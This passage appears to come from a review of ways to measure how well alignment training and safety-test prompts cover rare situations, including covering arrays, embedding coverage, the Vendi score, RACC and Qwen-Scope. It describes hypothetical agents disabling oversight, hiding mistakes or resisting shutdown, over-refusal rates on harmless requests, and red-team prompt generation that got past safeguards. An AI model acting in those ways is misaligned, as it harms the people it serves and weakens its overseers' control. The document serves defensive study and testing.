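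Pooling models adds new kinds of content when the models have different gaps. In *Argument Collapse*, pooling raised the share of human arguments recovered from about half to 73.9%, mostly by adding the easier ones. Yang and colleagues found that each extra model contributed less, and that the whole pool still covered less than a single human sample. *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (2026) is more encouraging. It compared questions that models wrote to specify what a knowledge base should be able to answer. In two broad subjects, the sets from different models barely overlapped, so a second generator would clearly add something there. But both models may still have missed the rare cases.

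Fine-tuning on human data can correct the proportions. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four gave matching answers between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 examples, all four were typically within 10% of the human rate. With fewer examples, one model's answers were less varied than before fine-tuning.

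The survey questions listed the possible answers, so the models learned to choose among them in better proportions and did not need to think of new ones. A developer would also need examples from the target distribution, and examples of tail cases are scarce. Even prompts that matched real use perfectly would include too few tail cases to train on.

### Naming the rare case

A developer can avoid this loss by asking the generator for a rare case directly. But this works only for cases that somebody has named or that appear in a source such as an incident report or a list from another model.

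Instructions that name a rare situation also have to name it specifically. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues gave each model a human writer's main argument, tone and biography and asked it to write an essay as that person. The instructions did influence the essays, since all five models produced very similar supporting arguments when given the same writer's details. But when a single model wrote as different people who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique, compared with 41.0% of the people's own. The models tended to make general, hedged points where the people cited particular cases.

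If the same is true of prompts, a request for "an unattended agent in a hospital" will produce many prompts on that subject but few versions of the dilemma. For instance, the agent might always face a logging system and never a colleague's forged approval or a backup that it could delete. To get those missing versions, the developer would have to name the features that should vary, such as what the agent can access and who would be harmed. The developer can use verbalized sampling or a pool of models to find overlooked features, but these will also tend to be typical ones.

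## Combinatorial coverage of described situations

The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of features a developer decides to vary. Ten features with four values each can combine in about a million ways. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, makes the task manageable by covering every combination of a few values instead of every complete situation.

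### Covering arrays

Testers first describe each situation by its dimensions, such as level of oversight, and give each dimension a short list of values, such as none. The t-way coverage of a set of prompts is the share of all combinations of values of any t dimensions that appear in at least one prompt. Testers call a set with 100% t-way coverage a covering array. These four prompts form one for t = 2:

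| Prompt | Reviewer | Access to files | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | read only | low |
| 2 | present | can delete | high |
| 3 | absent | read only | high |
| 4 | absent | can delete | low |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs of values, so the four prompts cover all 12 pairs. However, no prompt combines an absent reviewer, the power to delete files and high stakes. If a model misbehaves whenever it can delete files and nobody is reviewing its work, prompt 4 can expose the problem. But if it misbehaves only when the stakes are also high, it will behave well on all four prompts. Covering every pair is enough only if failures depend on at most two conditions.

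The savings grow with the number of dimensions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show 13 tests that contain every three-way combination of ten on-off settings. Testing every complete combination would take 1,024. For n dimensions with v values each, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to

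v^t × log n

Adding a dimension therefore costs little, whereas raising t by one multiplies the number of tests by about v.

Adding a dimension can improve coverage without requiring more conversations. The OpenAI dataset described earlier has 180 combinations of trait and domain. A third dimension for oversight, with three levels, would raise the number of complete combinations to 540, but 180 conversations could still cover every pair of values if each trait and each domain appeared with all three levels. The developer would only need to add a line about oversight to the generator's instructions for each conversation.

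### How many conditions trigger a software failure

The choice of t depends on how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted these conditions in 329 error reports from a large NASA system for managing scientific data. In their example, a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes has a failure with two conditions. They compared their counts with earlier ones for medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide added failures in network security. For each number of conditions, the table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than that many.

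| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

In every system, one or two conditions were enough to cause most failures, and no failure needed more than six. SBA Research (2019), a research centre that teaches the method, later added failures from more systems, including the database MySQL, and also found none that involved more than six variables. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a project page updated in 2025, gives the same limit for thousands of failure reports.

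Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions mattered, so a few of the higher counts may be too high. The reports may also underrepresent failures that need many conditions, because a failure that needs eight would seldom occur and would be hard to diagnose.

If testers knew that no failure depended on more than t conditions, covering all t-way combinations would be nearly as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues call this "pseudoexhaustive" testing. They say that t can't be known in advance, and suggest estimating it from past failures in similar systems. They also warn that the method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which may misbehave only after a particular series of steps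 in a long task.

### A worked example with six dimensions

Suppose a developer describes situations with the following dimensions. The lists are only illustrative, and choosing good ones is a separate problem.

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Role | adviser, coding assistant, research assistant, system administrator |
| Temptation | meet a deadline, hide a mistake, please the user, avoid being shut down |
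| Oversight | approval of every step, review afterwards, none |
| Tools | none, read only, can change systems |
| Severity | inconvenience, financial loss, danger to life |
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi |

There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 complete combinations but only 166 value pairs. Role and temptation form 16 pairs with each other. Each also forms 12 pairs with each of the other four dimensions, which adds 96, and those four form 54 pairs among themselves. The same method gives 732 triples.

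A pairwise set needs at least 16 prompts, because each prompt can contain only one of the 16 pairs of role and temptation. A three-way set needs at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. The next table compares these minimums with the average coverage of 20 prompts with values drawn uniformly at random.

| t | Combinations | Minimum prompts for full coverage | Average coverage of 20 random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
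| 2 | 166 | 16 | 84% |
| 3 | 732 | 48 | 42% |
| 4 | 1,809 | 144 | 15% |
| 6 | 1,296 | 1,296 | 1.5% |

The hospital agent from the earlier example is a system administrator that wants to meet a deadline, has no oversight and can change systems. Those four dimensions have 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations, so the chance that at least one of 20 random prompts contains this one is

1 − (143/144)^20 ≈ 13%

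A developer could therefore report 84% pairwise coverage for a set that probably lacks the hospital case. Choosing the 20 prompts more carefully would hardly help, because 20 prompts can cover at most 20 of the 144 combinations. The developer would need about 430 random prompts for a 95% chance of including the case. Model-written prompts would probably require a larger set, because the generator produces familiar values, such as a staffed office, more often.

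A developer who has thought of the hospital agent can ask for it directly. With a covering array, nobody has to think of the combination, because the array automatically pairs "system administrator" with "none" once someone has listed them as values. This partly solves the problem that generators rarely produce unusual combinations unless someone names them.

Counting combinations can also reveal when a pipeline has made a case milder. For example, when the hospital case turned into an IT manager's request for advice, the model's role changed from system administrator to adviser. If no other prompt covered the pair "system administrator, no oversight", the count would show it as missing.

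Measuring combinatorial coverage works only if the labels are accurate. Suppose a set includes 750 prompts about system administrators, all with some oversight, and the labelling model wrongly marks 1% of them as having none. About seven prompts will then appear to fill a cell (a combination of values) that is actually empty. Since one prompt is enough for a cell to count as covered, a person should read the prompts in any cell that has only a few.

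Some combinations make no sense, such as an adviser without tools who is tempted to switch off a server. Testers leave these out of the total, but doing so can hide a gap. If someone decides that no hospital would leave an agent unattended, testers drop that combination and the coverage percentage goes up.

Developers can also measure the coverage of a set of prompts they have already written. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues (2013), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, describe over 7,000 tests for spacecraft software with 82 settings. Engineers wrote the tests to check normal operation and various faults, without trying to cover combinations. Even so, the tests included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of settings. Counting only fully covered pairs is stricter than counting individual combinations of values. In a small example with four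 tests and four on-off settings, coverage is 33% by the stricter measure and 79% by the other. A coverage figure for a training set is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which measure it uses.

### Combinatorial tests of language models

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to safety tests for language models. It combined 14 categories of harm (such as self-harm and financial crime), six writing styles (such as slang and role-play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, 1,260 in total. Another GPT-3.5 call classified each response as safe or unsafe. In a separate check, this classifier correctly identified an average of 317 out of 353 unsafe responses.

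They compared prompts from three versions of their generator with 1,260 prompts from an existing dataset, 90 for each category of harm. On five of the seven models tested, at least two versions led to more than twice as many unsafe responses as the existing prompts did. On the other two, Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version led to 22% and 31% more.

It is unclear how much of this gain came from covering more combinations. The generator had access to 20 example prompts per category that had already produced unsafe responses from GPT-3.5, an advantage the existing dataset lacked. Changing how the prompts were written also made a large difference. When the generator could search recent news, unsafe responses from Llama 2 rose from 21 to 54, although the list of combinations stayed the same.

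*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), a study by BMW and two research institutions in Munich, tested covering arrays more directly. It compared four-way combinatorial testing with random choice and with an evolutionary search. The search began with 20 random combinations of features. A language model turned each one into a prompt, and another model scored the response. The search then mixed and altered the combinations that produced the worst responses, and repeated the process for two or three hours.

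In the safety tests, which covered six models, the search found failures at an average of 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. In tests of car navigation assistants, it found them at an average of 2.5 times the rate. Searching has the advantage of not needing to cover the full range of possibilities, which for the navigation assistants included 11,664,000 combinations of 13 features.

But a search concentrates on the kinds of failure it has already found, so it is less suited to finding gaps. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all methods into clusters of similar prompts and measured the share of clusters that each method reached. The table shows the average share for the safety tests.

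| Model | Search | Four-way | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 90% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% | 96% |

Four-way testing reached more clusters than the search on four of the six models, but it never did better than random choice. Sorokin and colleagues also found that the two methods produced similar numbers of failures. One likely reason is that a large random set already contains most small combinations. According to Kuhn and colleagues' guide, for systems with 10 to 25 settings, a random set the same size as a four-way covering array contains between 93% and over 99% of the four-way combinations. Covering the last few combinations at random takes many more tests. For ten settings with four values each, a covering array includes every triple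 in 151 tests, while a random set needs over 900.

In the random method in *STELLAR*, a program chose values at random from a list and told the generator to use them, rather than letting the generator choose its own. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having a list and drawing evenly on all of it, with or without a covering array. To guarantee that no pair or triple of listed values is missing, a developer still needs an array, or at least a check of the random set.

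Both studies tested models and did not train them. Their safety dimensions mostly describe the topic and wording of a user's request, such as its category of harm, its politeness or its spelling mistakes. None of the dimensions describes what the model can do or who is supervising it.

### Comparing a training set with another collection

For training data, it is often more useful to compare two collections than to compare one collection with every possible combination. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, argue that developers need measures of how complete their training data are, because those data in effect program the model. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to compare datasets, which later work calls set-difference coverage. If A is the training set and B is another collection, it equals

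(number of t-way combinations in B but not in A) ÷ (number of t-way combinations in B)

Despite the name, a low score is good. A score of 0 means that every combination in B also appears in the training set, and 1 means that none does.

Suppose B is a collection of incident reports. Across the six dimensions above, the reports contain 110 of the 166 possible pairs, and the training set contains 140. If 11 of the pairs in the reports are missing from the training set, the score is 11/110, or 10%, and the developer can write prompts for those 11 pairs. In the reverse comparison, 41 of the 140 pairs in the training set, or 29%, do not appear in the reports. The prompts containing those pairs may be unnecessary, or they may anticipate incidents that have not happened yet.

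This measure avoids impossible combinations, since everything in B has occurred or somebody has at least written it down. But it can't reveal a tail case that is missing from both collections. A comparison with ordinary conversations would probably miss the hospital agent. Incident reports or scenarios from safety experts would be more likely to include it.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried the measure on images of handwritten digits. They described each image by four dimensions: which digit it showed, whether the digit had a closed loop, how dense the writing was, and which of 25 regions the image fell into when compressed by another network. They trained a classifier on 9,000 upright images and tested it on rotated ones. They then split the test images into those whose pairs of values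 had all occurred in training and those with at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with no new pairs | Accuracy with a new pair | Pairs in the test set but not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% |

At every angle, the classifier did worse on images with a new pair, so the measure identified harder cases. But accuracy also collapsed on images whose pairs had all appeared in training, because rotation was the main change and was not one of the four dimensions. Similarly, a model could misbehave in situations that count as fully covered under a developer's list if the list omits the feature that matters.

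The steady fall in accuracy that Cody and colleagues report as set-difference coverage rose holds only for the share of training pairs missing from the test set, which rose from 4% to 28%. A developer looking for gaps in training needs the share of test pairs missing from the training set, which is in the last column of the table. That share stayed between 5% and 10% at all six angles, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. In this experiment, the score was useful for picking out difficult images but predicted the classifier's overall accuracy poorly.

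They also tested whether a broader training set helped, by training one classifier on 9,000 images rotated by 15° and another on 12,000 images at 0°, 15° and 30°. On 30,000 test images rotated by 30°, 45° and 60°, the broader set reduced the number with a new pair from 1,337 to 232. Accuracy on the remaining images was 85% with the broader set and 75% with the narrower one. The second classifier also had more training images, including some at 30°, one of the test angles, so better coverage may not explain the whole difference.

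When Cody and colleagues trained the upright classifier further on only images with a new pair, its average accuracy at steep angles did not improve. Mixing those images into a random sample gave worse results than using the random sample alone. Results improved when the extra images came from the whole region around a missing case. For alignment training, this suggests writing prompts for related situations as well as for the empty cell. However, Cody and colleagues measured only average accuracy, so the extra training may have improved performance on the rare images without affecting the average.

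All these measures count a combination as covered after one appearance. This makes sense for most traditional software, where a faulty combination causes a failure every time. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a model learns from repetition, so one example may have no effect. They measured how often each combination appeared in a training set. In a pilot study with one dataset and several older machine learning methods, making some combinations much more common than others sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it. Adding data did not always remove the effect, and standard measures of feature importance did not predict it.

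A developer can require each combination to appear several times. In the six-dimensional example, ten appearances of every pair would take at least 160 prompts, and ten of every triple at least 480. Those numbers are small for a training set, but nobody knows whether ten examples are enough to teach good behaviour. Tests need repetition too. If a model fails on 20% of prompts with a given combination, a tester needs 14 such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

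### How well the method suits alignment

No ready-made list of situations exists, so a developer can always add another dimension, such as whether the user is distressed or whether the model has already made a mistake. Raising t does not help with a missing dimension, as the rotated digits show.

Nobody has shown that alignment failures depend on only a few conditions, either. *TestifAI* (2026), which concerns tests of image-recognition systems and similar models, describes this as an assumption of the method. The pattern in ordinary software may not carry over to language models. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues suggests that software failures may need few conditions because programs contain few complicated decisions. Of 7,685 branching statements in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on one or two. A language model does not choose its response through such statements,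 and any part of the prompt may influence the response.

Alignment training could also remove a model's simple failures and leave the more complicated ones. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that testing and use remove simple faults first, so the remaining faults take more conditions to trigger. If developers have already corrected a model's behaviour in common situations, its remaining failures may occur in unusual combinations of conditions that a pairwise set would miss.

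Some weak evidence points the other way. Ugarte and colleagues found that the category of harm and the writing style each had a large effect on how often models gave unsafe responses. Single conditions evidently matter for harmful requests, but it is unclear whether they also matter when an agent disables its own supervision.

Li and colleagues made a related criticism of coverage measures based on a network's internal activity. They argued that most possible combinations are artificial inputs that would never occur naturally, and that coverage did not correlate with errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues reply that set-difference coverage compares two collections of natural inputs, and they cite the digit experiment as evidence of a correlation. The first point is convincing and applies equally well to prompts. The second is weaker, because the correlation appeared in only one direction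 and vanished without the dimension based on compressed images. Cody and colleagues had to find a dimension that responded to rotation before the measure could work.

Developers could test the assumption that failures depend on only a few conditions by taking situations in which a model is known to misbehave, replacing one condition at a time with a harmless one, and running each version often enough to see whether the failure rate drops. The number of conditions that make a difference would indicate which t to use. With a dozen dimensions of four values each, full coverage takes at least 16 prompts if two conditions matter, 64 if three do, and 4,096 if six do.

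## Coverage measured with embeddings and model activations

Several coverage measures don't need the list of dimensions that combinatorial coverage depends on. They convert each prompt into a long series of numbers and look for gaps among these numbers. Some use an embedding model, a neural network that learns to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A prompt's numbers, called its embedding, work like coordinates, so the distance between two prompts' embeddings indicates how much the prompts differ in meaning. Other measures use the internal activity, or activations, of the language model that the developer is training or testing.

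### Nearest-neighbour coverage of a reference set

With embeddings, a developer can compare synthetic prompts with a reference set, such as real conversations or incident reports. A common way to do this comes from research on generated images. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, take each reference item in turn and draw a ball around it that just reaches its kth nearest neighbour in the reference set. The item counts as covered if at least one synthetic item falls inside the ball, and

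coverage = covered reference items ÷ all reference items

With k = 5, a real prompt counts as covered if some synthetic prompt is at least as close to it as its fifth-nearest real neighbour.

Even a perfect generator, whose prompts come from the same distribution as the real ones, scores below 100%. If the two sets are large and equal in size, each of the k items nearest to a given reference item is equally likely to be real or synthetic. The reference item is uncovered only if all k are real, so the expected coverage is 1 − 1/2^k, or 96.9% for k = 5. A smaller synthetic set scores lower. With 1,000 synthetic prompts, 10,000 real ones and k = 5, a perfect generator would cover about 38%.

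A coverage figure therefore needs a control. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) reports that model-written case notes covered 56.6% of real ones, compared with 97.1% for a control set of real notes. It also reports recall, which draws the balls around the synthetic items and counts the real items inside them. Recall was 14.4% for the synthetic notes and 80.0% for the control. The balls are small when synthetic notes resemble one another, so recall falls sharply when a generator's output is repetitive. Because the synthetic notes reached 58% of the control's score on coverage but only 18% on recall, a developer who reports "coverage" needs to say whether the balls were drawn around the real or the synthetic items.

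The test is most lenient for the rarest cases because of the size of their balls. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) point out in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* that items in sparsely populated regions have much larger balls. A routine coding request has many close neighbours, so only a very similar synthetic prompt can cover it. But if a reference set contains a single report about an unattended hospital agent, the report's fifth-nearest neighbour might be an ordinary question about hospital software, and any synthetic prompt on that subject could then cover the report. One remedy is to put several versions of each tail case in the reference set. With k = 5 and six similar versions, each version's ball reaches no further than the most distant of the other five.

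Salvy and colleagues propose a stricter measure, which gives a real item full credit only if its ball contains at least k synthetic items, and partial credit if it contains fewer. They rescale the result so that a score of 70% is equivalent to a set in which 70% of the items are good and the rest are useless. The new measure corrects a fault in the original, which lets a few synthetic items in a crowded region cover many real ones. But it does not shrink the large balls around rare items, and they tested it on images.

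### The Vendi score

Without a reference set, a developer can still measure how much the prompts differ from one another. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted a measure that ecologists use to count the species in a habitat. The developer chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for two identical prompts and 0 for two completely different ones, and applies it to every pair of the n prompts. The results form an n × n matrix. After dividing every entry by n, the developer computes the matrix's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and describe how the prompts group together. Then

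Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where any term with λᵢ = 0 counts as zero. The score is 1 if all the prompts are identical and n if no two have anything in common, so it works as an effective number of different prompts.

The calculation is easy when prompts fall into groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. The nonzero eigenvalues are then just the groups' shares of the prompts. This invented example has two sets of 100:

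| Kind of situation | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 25 | 40 |
| Medical questions | 25 | 30 |
| Legal questions | 25 | 20 |
| Travel planning | 25 | 0 |
| Unattended agents | 0 | 10 |
| **Vendi score** | **4.0** | **3.6** |

Set A is more diverse but contains no unattended agents. The Vendi score treats travel planning and unattended agents as interchangeable, since each is one more group. Nearest-neighbour coverage would reveal the gap in set A if the reference set included some unattended agents.

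The score also changes very little when a developer starts to fill such a gap. If a set has 10,000 prompts split evenly among set A's four groups, adding the first unattended-agent prompt raises the score from 4 to about 4.004. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the measure to a family of scores that give more or less weight to rare groups. At one extreme, every group counts equally regardless of size, and the same addition would raise the score from 4 to 5. That version works better for clearly separated groups than for real prompts. Nearly all real prompts differ a little, so small differences in wording would count as much as a new kind of situation.

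Diversity scores in general have difficulty with real text. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on series of datasets in which only one property changed: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how much the categories differed. On simulated data, the Vendi score put the datasets in nearly the right order for all three properties. On sentences from Wikipedia, its rank correlation with the right order averaged 0.77, and the best measure achieved 0.88. None of the 21 responded to only one property. A higher score after a developer adds prompts may therefore mean that the set contains new kinds of situation, or only that its existing kinds are more evenly balanced.

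The results also depended on the embedding model. When Su and colleagues used one that responds to writing style, the scores failed to capture differences in meaning. Coverage scores for alignment prompts could have a similar problem, because an embedding that mostly reflects the subject of a long prompt may barely change when one sentence establishes that nobody is on duty.

### Neuron coverage and its critics

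Researchers first developed coverage measures based on a model's internal activity for smaller neural networks, many of them for recognising images. DeepXplore (2017) introduced neuron coverage, modelled on statement coverage in ordinary software. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons, its basic computing units, whose activity exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. DeepGauge (2018) added finer measures. One divides each neuron's normal range of activity into sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. Another counts the neurons that are among the most active for at least one input.

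Li and colleagues argued that such measures did not track a network's errors on natural inputs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RACC* that some of the measures are impractical for a language model with billions of parameters, because they require a record of every neuron's range over the whole training set. They also argue that almost any change in a prompt activates different neurons, whether or not the change matters for safety.

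Their data show another weakness, that neuron coverage reaches its maximum almost immediately. In each of three language models, 100 harmful prompts from only two categories of harm activated 98–99% of the neurons. The benchmark had eight other categories, but a reader could not tell from that figure that they were missing.

### RACC: coverage of safety concepts

Wei and colleagues, at Peking University, propose measuring coverage only along directions of internal activity that relate to harm. Their method, published in February 2026, works as follows:

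1. The tester assembles a calibration set of harmful prompts. Wei and colleagues used 100, balanced across the categories of a public benchmark.
2. The model reads these prompts, and the tester records its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Wei and colleagues used four middle layers and averaged the resulting scores.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most. Wei and colleagues kept 64. In one model, the leading directions included ones for deception, harassment, violence and self-harm.
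4. For each test prompt x and direction j, the tester computes a concept activation, which is the position of the prompt's hidden state h(x) along that direction: fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ). Here vⱼ is the direction and μ is the average hidden state of the calibration set.
5. Six criteria convert the activations into coverage scores.

The simplest criterion is the share of the n directions that at least one prompt activates above a threshold ε:

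single-feature coverage = (number of directions j with fⱼ(x) > ε for some prompt x) ÷ n

The pairwise criterion requires one prompt to activate two directions at once:

pairwise coverage = (number of pairs i < j with fᵢ(x) > ε and fⱼ(x) > ε for the same prompt x) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2)

With 64 directions, there are 2,016 pairs. This resembles pairwise coverage of described situations, except that nobody has to name the dimensions. The other four criteria are as follows.

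| Criterion | What it measures the share of |
|---|---|
| Top-k feature coverage | Directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Levels of activation that the prompts reach, with ten levels for each direction |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that contain at least one test prompt, out of 32 found in the calibration set |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one test prompt far from their centre |

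To check these criteria, Wei and colleagues began with a set of harmful prompts and added more prompts of various kinds. They ran the tests on Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with prompts from the SorryBench and ORBench benchmarks. The table gives the average percentage increase in RACC's six criteria and in five neuron-level measures.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
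|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | 5.82 | 8.75 | 11.02 | 7.90 |
| Paraphrases of existing ones | 1.74 | 7.77 | 6.74 | 21.65 |
| Harmless requests | 0.76 | 21.56 | 2.68 | 43.26 |
| Requests that got past the model's safeguards | 7.67 | 9.60 | 17.89 | 12.89 |

Adding harmless requests to the SorryBench set raised the neuron-level average by 21.56% but RACC's by only 0.76%. A tester relying on neuron coverage could therefore raise the score most by adding prompts that test nothing. RACC was also better at choosing prompts. When half of the candidates from SorryBench were paraphrases or harmless requests, 70% of the prompts in the half that RACC ranked highest were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-level measures.

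RACC's average was also lower when harm categories were missing from a prompt set. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of categories in a 100-prompt set from two to ten, RACC's average rose by 52% and the neuron-level average rose by 1%.

The evidence that RACC favours the most effective prompts is weaker. Wei and colleagues say that successful attacks consistently add more coverage than ordinary harmful requests, whatever the settings, but when they varied the settings on Vicuna, this was true in only 6 of 48 comparisons. These comparisons also don't show whether a set of tests with a high score will find more failures.

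The scores also depend heavily on the threshold and the model. On Vicuna, the same SorryBench prompts had a single-feature coverage of 72% with a threshold of 3 and 20% with a threshold of 8. At the default threshold of 5, SorryBench prompts covered 49% of the directions in Llama and 99% in Qwen. Pairwise coverage in Qwen was already about 100%, so it could not show an improvement. Wei and colleagues also describe a version that sets the thresholds from the calibration data, but a percentage from one model is still a poor guide to coverage in another. The largest model they tested had 13 billion parameters.

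A more basic limit is that RACC measures coverage only against what the calibration set contains. Wei and colleagues built calibration sets from just two of ORBench's ten categories. Test prompts from two other categories scored 25% lower than equally varied prompts from the calibration categories. The researchers reasonably treat this as proof that RACC measures the intended concepts. But it also means that if a category is missing from the calibration set, a tester can leave it out of the test set without lowering the coverage score much.

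For alignment training, this limit affects more than the choice of categories. The prompt for the unattended hospital agent asks only for a routine transfer of records, so RACC would probably treat it much like the harmless requests in the experiment and give it almost no credit. To measure coverage of such prompts, a developer would first need a calibration set of situations in which an agent could cause harm while doing legitimate work, and nobody has shown that RACC works with such a set.

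### Finding the features that safety data miss

RACC measures existing prompts, while *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026) describes a way to find gaps in training data and write prompts to fill them. The method, from the developers of the Qwen models, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's hidden states from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. For example, strengthening a feature for classical Chinese made the model write in that style.

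The team used Qwen3-8B and a dictionary of about 65,000 features. They ran a sample of existing safety training data through the model and recorded which features became active on at least one example. Each feature had a short description in ordinary language, which a model can write after reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Many of the features that stayed inactive would be irrelevant to safety, so a judge model scored how useful each description was for safety training. Features that scored highly but were never active on the sample became the main targets.

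For each target, a model turned the description into a direct request, then rewrote the request in less obvious ways. It also wrote the response that the trained model should learn, a refusal if the request was harmful and a helpful answer otherwise. The team then ran each prompt through Qwen3-8B and kept it only if it activated the intended feature. This check helps catch prompts that became milder during rewriting.

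The team measured coverage as the share of safety-relevant features that at least one example activated. Their targeted prompts reached 99.74%. The same number of model-written safety prompts without specific targets left a substantial share of the features uncovered, as did samples from the existing dataset. The targeted score is high partly because the team discarded prompts that missed their targets, but it still shows that a model can write a suitable prompt for almost any of these features, given a description.

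The team then trained Qwen3-8B on general instructions combined with different safety data. The next table gives the results as percentages. The third column appears to be the share of harmless requests the model refused, because with that reading, accuracy equals the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless requests.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
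|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 existing | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

Replacing untargeted synthetic examples with targeted ones raised accuracy from 72.00% to 77.75%, close to the result with 120,000 existing examples. All of the gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. The model complied with slightly more harmful requests, 24% instead of 20%. The refusal and compliance rates are all multiples of 0.5%, so the team probably tested about 200 requests of each kind. If so, the four-point increase could easily be due to chance, but the drop in unnecessary refusals is probably too large to be.

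So the targeted data taught the model to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, without teaching it to refuse more harmful ones. That is a benefit, but the method was meant to reach unsafe behaviour that ordinary safety data miss. The test requests came from the same source as the existing training data, so the experiment did not test rare cases separately. A more direct test would leave some of the missing features out of the synthetic data, then compare the model's behaviour on requests that activate those features with its behaviour on requests that activate the features it was trained on.

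Developers can also use these features to compare two collections of prompts. In the team's analysis of mathematics tests, 63% of the features active in a set of school problems were also active in a set of competition problems, but only 10% of the competition set's features were active in the school set. The same calculation would show which features are active in incident reports but never in a training set. This works like set-difference coverage, but with features instead of combinations of named values.

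### Gaps that each measure misses

The table shows how a training set could lack the unattended hospital agent while each measure gives a reassuring result.

| Measure | What it compares the prompts with | Why the gap could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour coverage | A reference set | The reference set has no such case, or has only one and a prompt about hospital software covers it |
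| Vendi score | One another | Variety elsewhere keeps the score high |
| RACC | Directions found in harmful prompts | The missing prompt contains no harmful request |
| Qwen-Scope's feature coverage | Features that a judge model considers relevant to safety | Separate prompts activate the features for hospitals, servers and logging |

A reference set from a public benchmark is particularly risky. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that a benchmark fixes the harms, types of attack and contexts in advance, and cannot show whether these match the harms that occur in deployment.

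Qwen-Scope's method avoids a fixed list of situations, because its features come from the much wider range of text in the model's initial training data. But it checks features one at a time, and the hospital agent is dangerous because of a combination. Checking every pair of 65,000 features would mean about 2.1 billion checks, most of them on meaningless pairs. The judge model also determines which features count toward the total. If it labels "server administration" irrelevant to safety, nobody will notice that the feature is missing.

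These measures may miss some distinctions between prompts. A developer can detect that a feature is missing from the training data only if the feature is in the dictionary, and whoever builds the dictionary chooses its size. For two of the models, the Qwen team released dictionaries of both 32,000 and 128,000 features, the larger ones to capture finer detail. A developer can test for missed distinctions by writing pairs of prompts that differ in a single fact, such as whether a reviewer is on duty, and checking whether the embedding or the active features change.

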